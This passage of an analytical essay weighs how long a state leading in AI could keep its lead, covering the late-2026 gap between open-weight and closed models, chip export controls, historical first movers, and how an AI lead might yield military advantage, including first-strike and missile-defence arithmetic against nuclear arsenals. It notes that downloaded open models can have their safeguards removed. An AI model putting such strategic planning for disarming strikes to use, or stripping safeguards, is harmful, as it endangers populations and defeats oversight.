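Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion. In his view, OpenAI's statements and products did more to spread o1's methods than spying did, and companies will go on selling their products. He also sees no reason why copying should stay slow while invention speeds up, because the follower would have AIs too, and they would start with clues that the inventors never had.

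Davidson and Kokotajlo had different followers in mind. Davidson meant one with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo meant one that had only human engineers, or AI six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead might then mean about a million times as much effective computing (computing power multiplied by efficiency). He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He accepted that reverse engineering might be too slow for a follower that far behind.

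Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the period after AI software stops improving so fast, when the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. Davidson thought the follower would have time to recover if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by then. Davidson granted that this would decide the outcome, but he doubted that factories could multiply so quickly, partly because the leader would need help from existing companies. For example, ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent rival could buy ASML, hire away its staff and suppliers, or steal its data.

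Kokotajlo's case for secrecy is strongest for research that stays inside a data centre and weakest for anything the leader sells. A leader that wants to keep its secrets may therefore have to give up much of its income, just when it could use the money to buy more chips. The case also fits poorly with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about theft. If AIs do the research, much of what they know is in their weights and files. Even if there are no human spies left, someone who copied those files would have the AI researchers as well as their findings.

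### The gap in late 2026

Most evidence about the present gap comes from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose makers sell only access. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries. It may overstate China's lag if Chinese companies have better models that they keep closed.

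Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and looks for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI does much the same with its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task each model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only hacking skills.

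| Source | What it measures | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figure shows how much the measured lag depends on the date. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. It will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it will drop.

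The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better show how a model handles unfamiliar problems. Hacking tests also tend to show a larger gap. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

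A day earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap between American and Chinese scores at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Both results can be right because they cover different skills. On a general test where the best models already score highly, the gap has to shrink even if the leader is still well ahead on harder problems.

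All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders cannot see them. China's public models seem to be about three to seven months behind, and perhaps somewhat more on unfamiliar problems.

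It is harder to tell whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. AISI's estimates of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but by December the institute thought the gap had broadly held since July.

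### What chip export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has both tightened and loosened the rules since. The rules have helped keep computing scarce in China, but Chinese companies have still built models only a few months behind the best American ones. According to Bloomberg analysts cited by ChinaTechNews, American laboratories rely on plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies work more efficiently and may give up some performance to do so.

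A lag of a few months does not show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them. By the arithmetic above, a follower that learned every method immediately but trained its models with half the leader's computing would be between four and five months behind, which is close to the measured lag. A follower with as many chips as the leader would be equally far behind if it learned each method four or five months late. The first follower would gain most from more chips and the second from better spies or researchers, but nobody can tell from the lag alone which of them China resembles.

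Chip controls would matter more if AIs did most of the research. Training one good model takes a limited amount of computing, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the amount is smaller than most outsiders thought. But the number of AI researchers a state can run, and the number of experiments they can try, depend directly on how many chips it has. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one side to outgrow the other is for the United States and its allies to extend today's chip controls. However, the controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, and it would be much harder to restrain if it had a complete chip industry.

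### Today's lag and an intelligence explosion

Today's lag of a few months could become much longer in an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies now learn a good deal from American products, but the leading laboratories might stop selling their best models once those models were more valuable as researchers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) notes that closed laboratories may also be able to train their models continuously on feedback from their users, an advantage that is hard to copy without those users. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could lengthen the lag further, since a follower with worse AI and fewer chips would take longer over each step than the leader did.

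The lag could also shrink. A stolen or distilled model that could do AI research would let the follower start its own intelligence explosion. No model that China could have copied in 2025 was capable of that. China's chips are currently spread across several competing companies, and its government could combine them in an emergency. The American government could do the same, but the side whose chips are now divided among more companies would gain more. The leader might also slow down on purpose. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed one large training run to January 2027.

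AP (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Followers' lag in hacking did not grow over roughly the same period, and may have shortened. This is some evidence against the idea that any acceleration leaves followers behind. It is weaker evidence about an acceleration of ten or a hundred times, or about a leader that has stopped selling its best models.

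### Matching the leader or reaching a dangerous level

AISI's December results support Adler's point that a follower can become dangerous without overtaking the leader. Open models still trailed closed ones in hacking skills by about as much as before, but on three new tests Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June 2026. Anyone can download Kimi and remove its safeguards, and its developer, Moonshot, cannot recall it. AISI treats the gap as a warning period before the leader's current abilities become available to everyone without safeguards.

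Reaching a fixed level of capability also takes less computing every year, whatever the leader does. Nesov considers the possibility that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and guesses that methods discovered since then would cut this to 10²⁶. If the requirement fell sixfold a year from the original figure, the same level would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 8 × 10²⁴ after two. Secrecy would slow the fall for a rival, but the rival's own researchers would eventually find some of the same methods. The falling requirement worried backslashN, who started the discussion, because many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large collections of chips, and a dangerous model that needs less computing is easier to train undetected.

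The danger from a rival reaching a given level of capability depends on what the leader has done in the meantime. If the leader has used its lead to repair its software, a rival that matches the leader's hacking ability from a year earlier may find few weaknesses left to exploit. Preparation helps less against weapons that are hard to defend against. A leader that always stayed six months ahead would have six months to prepare for each new threat from its rival, which would not be enough for some threats.

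## How long first movers have kept their lead in markets, industry and arms

Past races between companies and between states over new technologies give some idea of how long a lead in AI might last. Sytsma notes that people who expect a lead in AGI to fade point to this history, while those who expect it to last think AGI may differ from earlier technologies.

### Firms that entered a market first

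In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that the first firm into a market would lock in its customers and leave rivals permanently behind, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. *First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three mechanisms that could produce such an advantage. First, a pioneer gains experience sooner, which lowers its costs, and it may win the race for patents. Second, it can buy up scarce assets, such as the best sites or raw materials, before anyone else wants them. Third, its customers may find it expensive to switch, for example because they have trained their staff on its product.

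Followers have advantages too. They can use the pioneer's research without paying for it and see which designs fail. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a later review by Lieberman and Montgomery, cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented invention for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and had duplicated 60 percent of such inventions within four years. A new technology can also make the pioneer's strengths worthless, and the pioneer may be slow to adopt it for fear of losing sales of its existing product.

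Early studies suggested that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets on average, and that nearly half were market leaders. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) faulted the main databases for covering only surviving firms and for relying on firms to say whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52 percent of firms said they had been pioneers, including some that competed in the same market. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books written when each product was new to identify the first firm to sell it.

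In the 36 product categories they analysed this way, 47 percent of pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. Pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, counting failed firms as zero. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Surviving pioneers averaged a 19 percent share, so including the failures accounts for nearly half of the difference between the 10 percent average and the earlier studies' figure.

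The firms that led their markets in the early growth phase did much better than the pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years later, but only 8 percent failed, and their market share averaged 28 percent. These figures overstate the benefit of waiting, because Golder and Tellis chose these firms for their early success. The results also depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M sold a copying machine nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first to sell a plain-paper copier.

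States rarely disappear as firms do, so the failure rate of pioneers matters less to them than the time before a rival appears. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which that time fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. Fast technical change seems to hurt pioneers. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67 percent of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28 percent in non-durable goods, and they attribute the difference to more technological change in durables. The UCLA article reports that European companies that pioneered 2G mobile networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived.

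Samsung is an exception. It stayed ahead through several generations of memory chips because each new generation earned high profits before competitors arrived, and Samsung spent those profits on developing the next one. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that being first is better in some circumstances.

### How long countries took to adopt inventions

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies invented over the past two centuries, from steamships to the internet. Records rarely show when a country first adopted a technology, so they inferred the date from the growth in its use, which is steep soon after adoption and then levels off. For example, an American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788, and the growth of steam and motor shipping suggests that the United States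 adopted the technology in 1813 and Nigeria in 1959.

The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. The lag shrank steadily, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 for cotton spindles to 2 for 4G mobile networks. The newest technologies appear to spread faster than they do, because a country that has not yet adopted one has no lag to measure. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before 1950 as after it, so the acceleration is probably real.

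Most of the countries in these averages were too poor to rival the leading powers, so Japan is a more useful comparison. Until the Meiji restoration in 1868 it was far behind the West in technology, and in 1870 its income per person was 42 percent of the average for the countries that now belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. It adopted the major inventions of the twentieth century about as quickly as the United States did. By 1980 its income per person was 26 percent above the OECD average. Japan thus caught up in adopting new technology decades before it caught up in income.

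A country can also adopt a technology early but use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how long they took to adopt technologies, but grew in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, though they use 4G more. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged at about 4 percent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. A follower might therefore build its own superintelligence soon after the leader but run far fewer copies of it for a long time.

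### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first, and its share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Year | United Kingdom | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 32.8 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
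| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 6.2 |

Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for only about 20 to 40 years. In 1860 it had only just passed China, and the United States passed it before 1900. By 1913 Britain's share of world industrial production had fallen to 14 percent, behind Germany's 17.7 percent, according to a table published by Fordham University.

Britain led for longer in manufacturing per person. The historian Paul Bairoch's index of this, reprinted by Macmillan, sets Britain's 1900 level at 100. In 1860 Britain scored 64, the United States 21 and Germany 15. In 1900 the United States reached 69, about where Britain had been in 1864, so it was some 36 years behind. By 1913 it had overtaken Britain, by 126 to 115. It caught up so quickly because British output per person was growing slowly by then. When the leader is growing slowly, even a lag of decades can mean a modest gap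 in output. Germany scored 85 in 1913, a level Britain had reached more than thirty years earlier, but this was only about a quarter below Britain's 1913 score.

Britain had tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised how the new cotton-spinning machines worked, and built a successful mill in Rhode Island. Once American workers were nearly as productive as British ones, their greater numbers gave the United States the larger industry. A large population would help less in a contest between AIs, where the amount of labour depends on chips and electricity.

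In the Forethought article on outgrowing the world, Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for a rapid rise. He estimates that its share of world GDP grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a similar increase, with American output growing eightfold relative to everyone else's, could take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70 percent. But Britain never came close to half of world manufacturing, so its history cannot show whether a country with more than half would keep extending its lead.

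### HMS Dreadnought

Germany was decades behind Britain in manufacturing per person, but it copied Britain's most advanced warship in less than three years. Most battleships of 1905 carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, so it could hit harder at long range. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older battleships, so it could often choose the distance at which to fight. Germany's first ship of the same kind, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. A state willing to concentrate money and skilled people on one weapon can catch up in that weapon long before the rest of its economy catches up.

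The new design also reduced the value of Britain's existing fleet. Britain had far more of the older battleships than Germany, which had little hope of matching that number. From 1906 dreadnoughts mattered most, and Britain began with only one. Some retired British admirals complained that their own navy had made its fleet obsolete when it was at its strongest.

The defence of building HMS Dreadnought was that another country would soon have built a similar ship. The US Congress had authorised two battleships armed mainly with 12-inch guns in March 1905, and Japan began building one that May, though a shortage of guns forced it to change the design. If Britain had held back, its older ships would have lost their value anyway, and another navy would have had the first dreadnought.

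Britain stayed ahead by building more dreadnoughts. When Germany's first, the *Nassau*, entered service, the Royal Navy already had four, plus three battlecruisers, which were faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour. When war broke out in 1914, it still had roughly three of these modern ships for every two of Germany's. Britain's monopoly on the design lasted less than three years, but it kept its lead in numbers until the war because it was willing to spend heavily on shipbuilding.

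A state that reached superintelligence first could face the same problem. If its AI designed weapons that made today's ships and aircraft obsolete, its existing forces would lose much of their value. A rival that built similar weapons soon afterwards might then be closer to the leader in military strength than before, unless the leader had built many more in the meantime.

### Weapons that rivals found hard to copy

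The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Rich states can quickly acquire expensive equipment that fits their existing forces. If an innovation requires new training, careers and ways of fighting, fewer states adopt it and the leader keeps its advantage for longer. Newer organisations may do better than old ones because they have fewer habits to unlearn.

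Aircraft carriers illustrate Horowitz's argument. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918 but used carriers mainly to support its battleships. The United States and Japan learned to use them as the main striking force of a fleet, and overtook Britain. Since 1945 no country has come close to matching the American carrier force. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012 and had three by the end of 2025, while the United States had eleven. The American nuclear monopoly, by contrast, lasted only four years. Horowitz argues that bombs cost a great deal to develop but required less reorganisation, since an air force could drop them from aircraft it already knew how to fly.

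In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli put more weight on engineering. They compare Germany's response to the *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. German industry already had most of the skills needed to build a modern battleship. A stealth fighter has far more parts that must work together precisely, and much of the knowledge needed to build one comes from years of practice and is not written down, so stolen plans help only a little. The 1991 Gulf War showed Chinese officers what stealth aircraft could do, and Chinese hackers later stole data on American fighters. Even so, China's J-20 entered service only in about 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22.

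Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters and replaced their Russian engines with its own. Analysts still dispute how close the J-20 comes to the F-22, but the difficulty of making a stealth fighter delayed China by more than a decade rather than stopping it.

In both accounts, leads last longest when a follower needs experience that it cannot buy or steal. That describes advanced chips well, but not AI software. A thief who steals plans for a jet engine still has to learn how to make one, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product for anyone with the chips to run them. A leader can therefore expect its advantage in chips to outlast its advantage in software.

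### How superintelligence compares

Superintelligence differs most from these cases in how rapid change could affect the leader. In ordinary markets, rapid change tends to help followers, because a new generation of technology often starts from ideas that the leader has neglected. An AI that improved itself could look for those ideas too, and each generation would help build the next. The leader would then resemble Samsung, but would reinvest research ability as well as profits.

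Earlier technologies helped with research, but none could do it alone. Engineers on both sides of a rivalry worked at human speed, so Germany's three-year lag in battleships left it only three years of ordinary progress behind. The same lag would leave a follower much further behind during an intelligence explosion, so historical lags measured in years are little help in estimating how far behind a rival would be then. They are more useful for the period afterwards, when progress has slowed and the follower is copying machines and factories.

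Other conditions favour the follower. China is a large industrial power with strong AI companies, so its position is more like Germany's in 1906 than that of the poor countries that raise the average adoption lag. The leader may also have to wait for things that its AI cannot supply at once. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of chipmaking tools in which firms that were first with a new generation of tools failed when the masks and chemicals those tools needed were not ready. A state with superintelligence but few robots could similarly lose part of its lead while its rival caught up in software.

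The military evidence is also skewed toward well-known cases. Golder and Tellis corrected this bias for firms by counting forgotten pioneers, but nobody has made a similar list of military innovations. Historians write about the *Dreadnought* because it changed a famous arms race, and pay less attention to weapons that rivals matched at once or never thought worth copying. Gilli and Gilli's two cases are more than a century apart and involve different countries, so the complexity of the weapons may not be the only reason that China took longer than Germany.

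The leaders in these cases also mostly left their rivals free to catch up. A company cannot lawfully destroy a competitor's factory, and Britain did not attack German shipyards while they built dreadnoughts. A state with superintelligence might be able to stop its rival's programme by force or sabotage, and if it did, the usual catch-up time would no longer apply.

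## From an AI lead to a military advantage

To stop a rival's programme by force, the leading state would need weapons as well as better AI. Its scientists or AIs would have to research, design and test a new weapon, factories would have to produce it, and the armed forces would have to deploy it and train with it. A superintelligence might finish the research and design in weeks. It would speed up the later steps less, because it can't shorten a test flight, and factories have to be in place before production can start.

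### How long the steps take

Today these steps take years. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the navy estimates the programme is about 17 months behind schedule. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Better AI could prevent some failures, but when a missile did fail, engineers would still have to rebuild it and fly it again.

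People also slow the move from an AI lead to a military advantage, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of small decisions about factories, budgets and military units, made by people who want different things. Fearon therefore expects the state that best reorganises its defence industry to gain the most militarily, and that reorganisation depends more on the state's politics than on its AI.

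Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its AI conceives a new weapon. Research and design take two months, testing three, production eight, and deployment and training five, so the weapon is ready in month 18. The rival has had equally good AI since month six. If the rival can counter the weapon as soon as it has such AI, the leader gains an advantage only when the steps take less time in total than the rival's lag. Automated factories might cut the total from 18 months to five, leaving the leader one month to use the weapon.

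Countermeasures usually take time too, which helps the leader. If the rival catches up in AI in month 6 and then needs ten months to build them, they are ready in month 16. That is two months before the 18-month weapon but eleven months after the five-month one. A weapon that took twelve months to build would give the leader a four-month advantage, even though it took twice as long as the lag. The rival can shorten this advantage by starting on countermeasures before catching up in AI.

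Cyberweapons don't require most of these steps, since a state can use a newly discovered software flaw without building a factory. For other weapons, the advantage depends on how cheaply AI can make hardware. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration, which are mostly office work, make up about half of spending at one and about 70 percent at the other.

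If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of parts, materials and factory work would also have to fall three- to fivefold. Pimpale thinks parts would become much cheaper, because their prices include the suppliers' own research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Such a large drop in price is plausible for specialised electronics but less so for fuel or steel.

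### The case for a decisive advantage

In *The free world must prevail*, part of his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the world's fourth largest, had prepared defences, and had at least about as many troops and tanks as the coalition. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

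He reasons that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As in Kokotajlo's argument about thirty-year leads, the size of the military advantage depends on the pace of progress. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead equals only five years of progress at the usual pace. It would match the coalition's lead only at 40 to 60 times the usual pace.

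The Gulf War also shows how much work comes after weapons research. Coalition members had built their weapons and trained with them long before Iraq invaded Kuwait, but they still spent more than five months moving forces to the region, and then over five weeks bombing Iraqi forces before the ground war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter them.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that such "superweapons" might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon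 that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation and do as it liked with its rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

### Fighting a smarter opponent

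Alex Weisiger (2025) disputes even the lower of these levels. His essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people easily overstate the advantages of moving first in war. Good commanders make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. When Germany defeated France in 1940, its plan relied on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. Had they recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Even if an AI had found the best plan available to Germany, that plan could still have failed.

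In an extreme example from Fearon, a general chooses between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can predict the choice, because it does not have detailed enough information about the toss.

Weisiger accepts that speed might help the leader more than cleverness. Drone swarms could overwhelm local defences by reacting faster than people can. But in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting, and an army that relied on advanced machines would have to keep replacing the ones it lost, so its rate of production would limit what its AI could achieve. The leading state would also still have to govern after a victory. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and a lack of military power was not the reason.

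Weisiger concedes that an unprepared army should not fight an elite one, which is close to what Aschenbrenner infers from the Gulf War. They disagree mainly about whether superintelligence could leave a modern great power as far behind as Iraq was. Weisiger's examples come from wars in which both sides adapted at human speed. If the leader's weapons improved every month and its rival needed a year to respond, counter-innovation would protect the rival much less than it has protected Russia or Ukraine. Russia's cyberattacks failed to disable Ukrainian society, but they were the work of human hackers, so their failure is weaker evidence about what superhuman hackers could do.

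### Nuclear retaliation

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Fearon argues that this capability changes the value of military strength. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now an invader would risk losing cities, however good its army was.

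He compares war between great powers without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's survival much better than they protect distant or disputed territory. An AI lead could still help China seize Taiwan, or help the United States defend it.

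To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, prevent the order to fire them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, considered how AI might help with each.

**Submarines.** Seawater blocks most radar, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An AI could find them by combining faint sounds with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes. Pimpale proposes satellites that measure depth with pulses of light and could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. He acknowledges that the satellites would need clear weather, and that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously.

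Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is much more sceptical. Sanchez assessed quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. This is the strongest recent evidence that submarines will stay hidden, but a superintelligence might do several decades' research in a few years.

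Some countries' submarines are also easier to find than others'. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. China has only six missile submarines, with 72 warheads between them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

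**Mobile launchers.** China also has about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, which crews can drive between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and an AI that examined it all could greatly shrink the area an attacker would need to bomb. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think submarines and launchers will probably both survive, because the defender has cheap ways to respond, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

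AI could also help with the hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions, among the superweapons that might undermine deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist for the opposite conclusion, that such deception would protect deterrence by making the targets harder to find.

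An attacker could try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground that would survive a direct nuclear hit. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could attack command posts unusually quickly. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most likely way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. A state can protect its most important computers by keeping them off outside networks, but parts of the command system have to communicate by radio.

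Breaking the chain of command might not prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

**Missile defence.** A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to track it, tell its warhead from decoys and hit it. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

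Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender could afford to build more of them. But this requires a hundredfold fall in cost, and he predicts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. A leader could win at that ratio only by outspending its rival. It might be able to, since the leader ends up a hundred times richer in many of Sytsma's simulations. Fearon points out that the rival could still use nuclear torpedoes or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities.

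### How good a first strike would have to be

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700.

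Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the leader's attack and getting past its missile defence. If these chances are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. If the warheads are aimed at cities, the leader has about a 45 percent chance of losing at least one. If each warhead instead has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 percent.

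| Number of warheads | 1 in 1,000 chance each | 1 in 100 chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (China's may number this many on launchers) | 3% | 29% |
| 600 (about China's stockpile) | 45% | over 99% |
| 3,700 (US stockpile) | 98% | over 99% |
| 4,400 (Russian stockpile) | 99% | over 99% |

China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore face only about 34 ready to fire, though the attacker would also have to destroy the rest before Chinese crews could load them. In a crisis, China could load many more in advance. The other rows overstate the danger somewhat, because the stockpiles include warheads in storage. China's stockpile also includes about 100 warheads for missiles that cannot reach the American mainland, and leaving those out lowers the 45 percent to about 40.

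A leader could combine a first strike with missile defence. Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, considers a first strike that is 95 percent effective, which would leave 30 of 600 warheads. Aschenbrenner cites a 99 percent interception rate against Iran's 2024 attack on Israel. If a defence could do as well against nuclear missiles, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one of the 30 warheads got through. To push that risk below 1 percent, the leader would have to reduce each of the original 600 warheads' chance of surviving the strike and getting past the defence to about 1 in 60,000.

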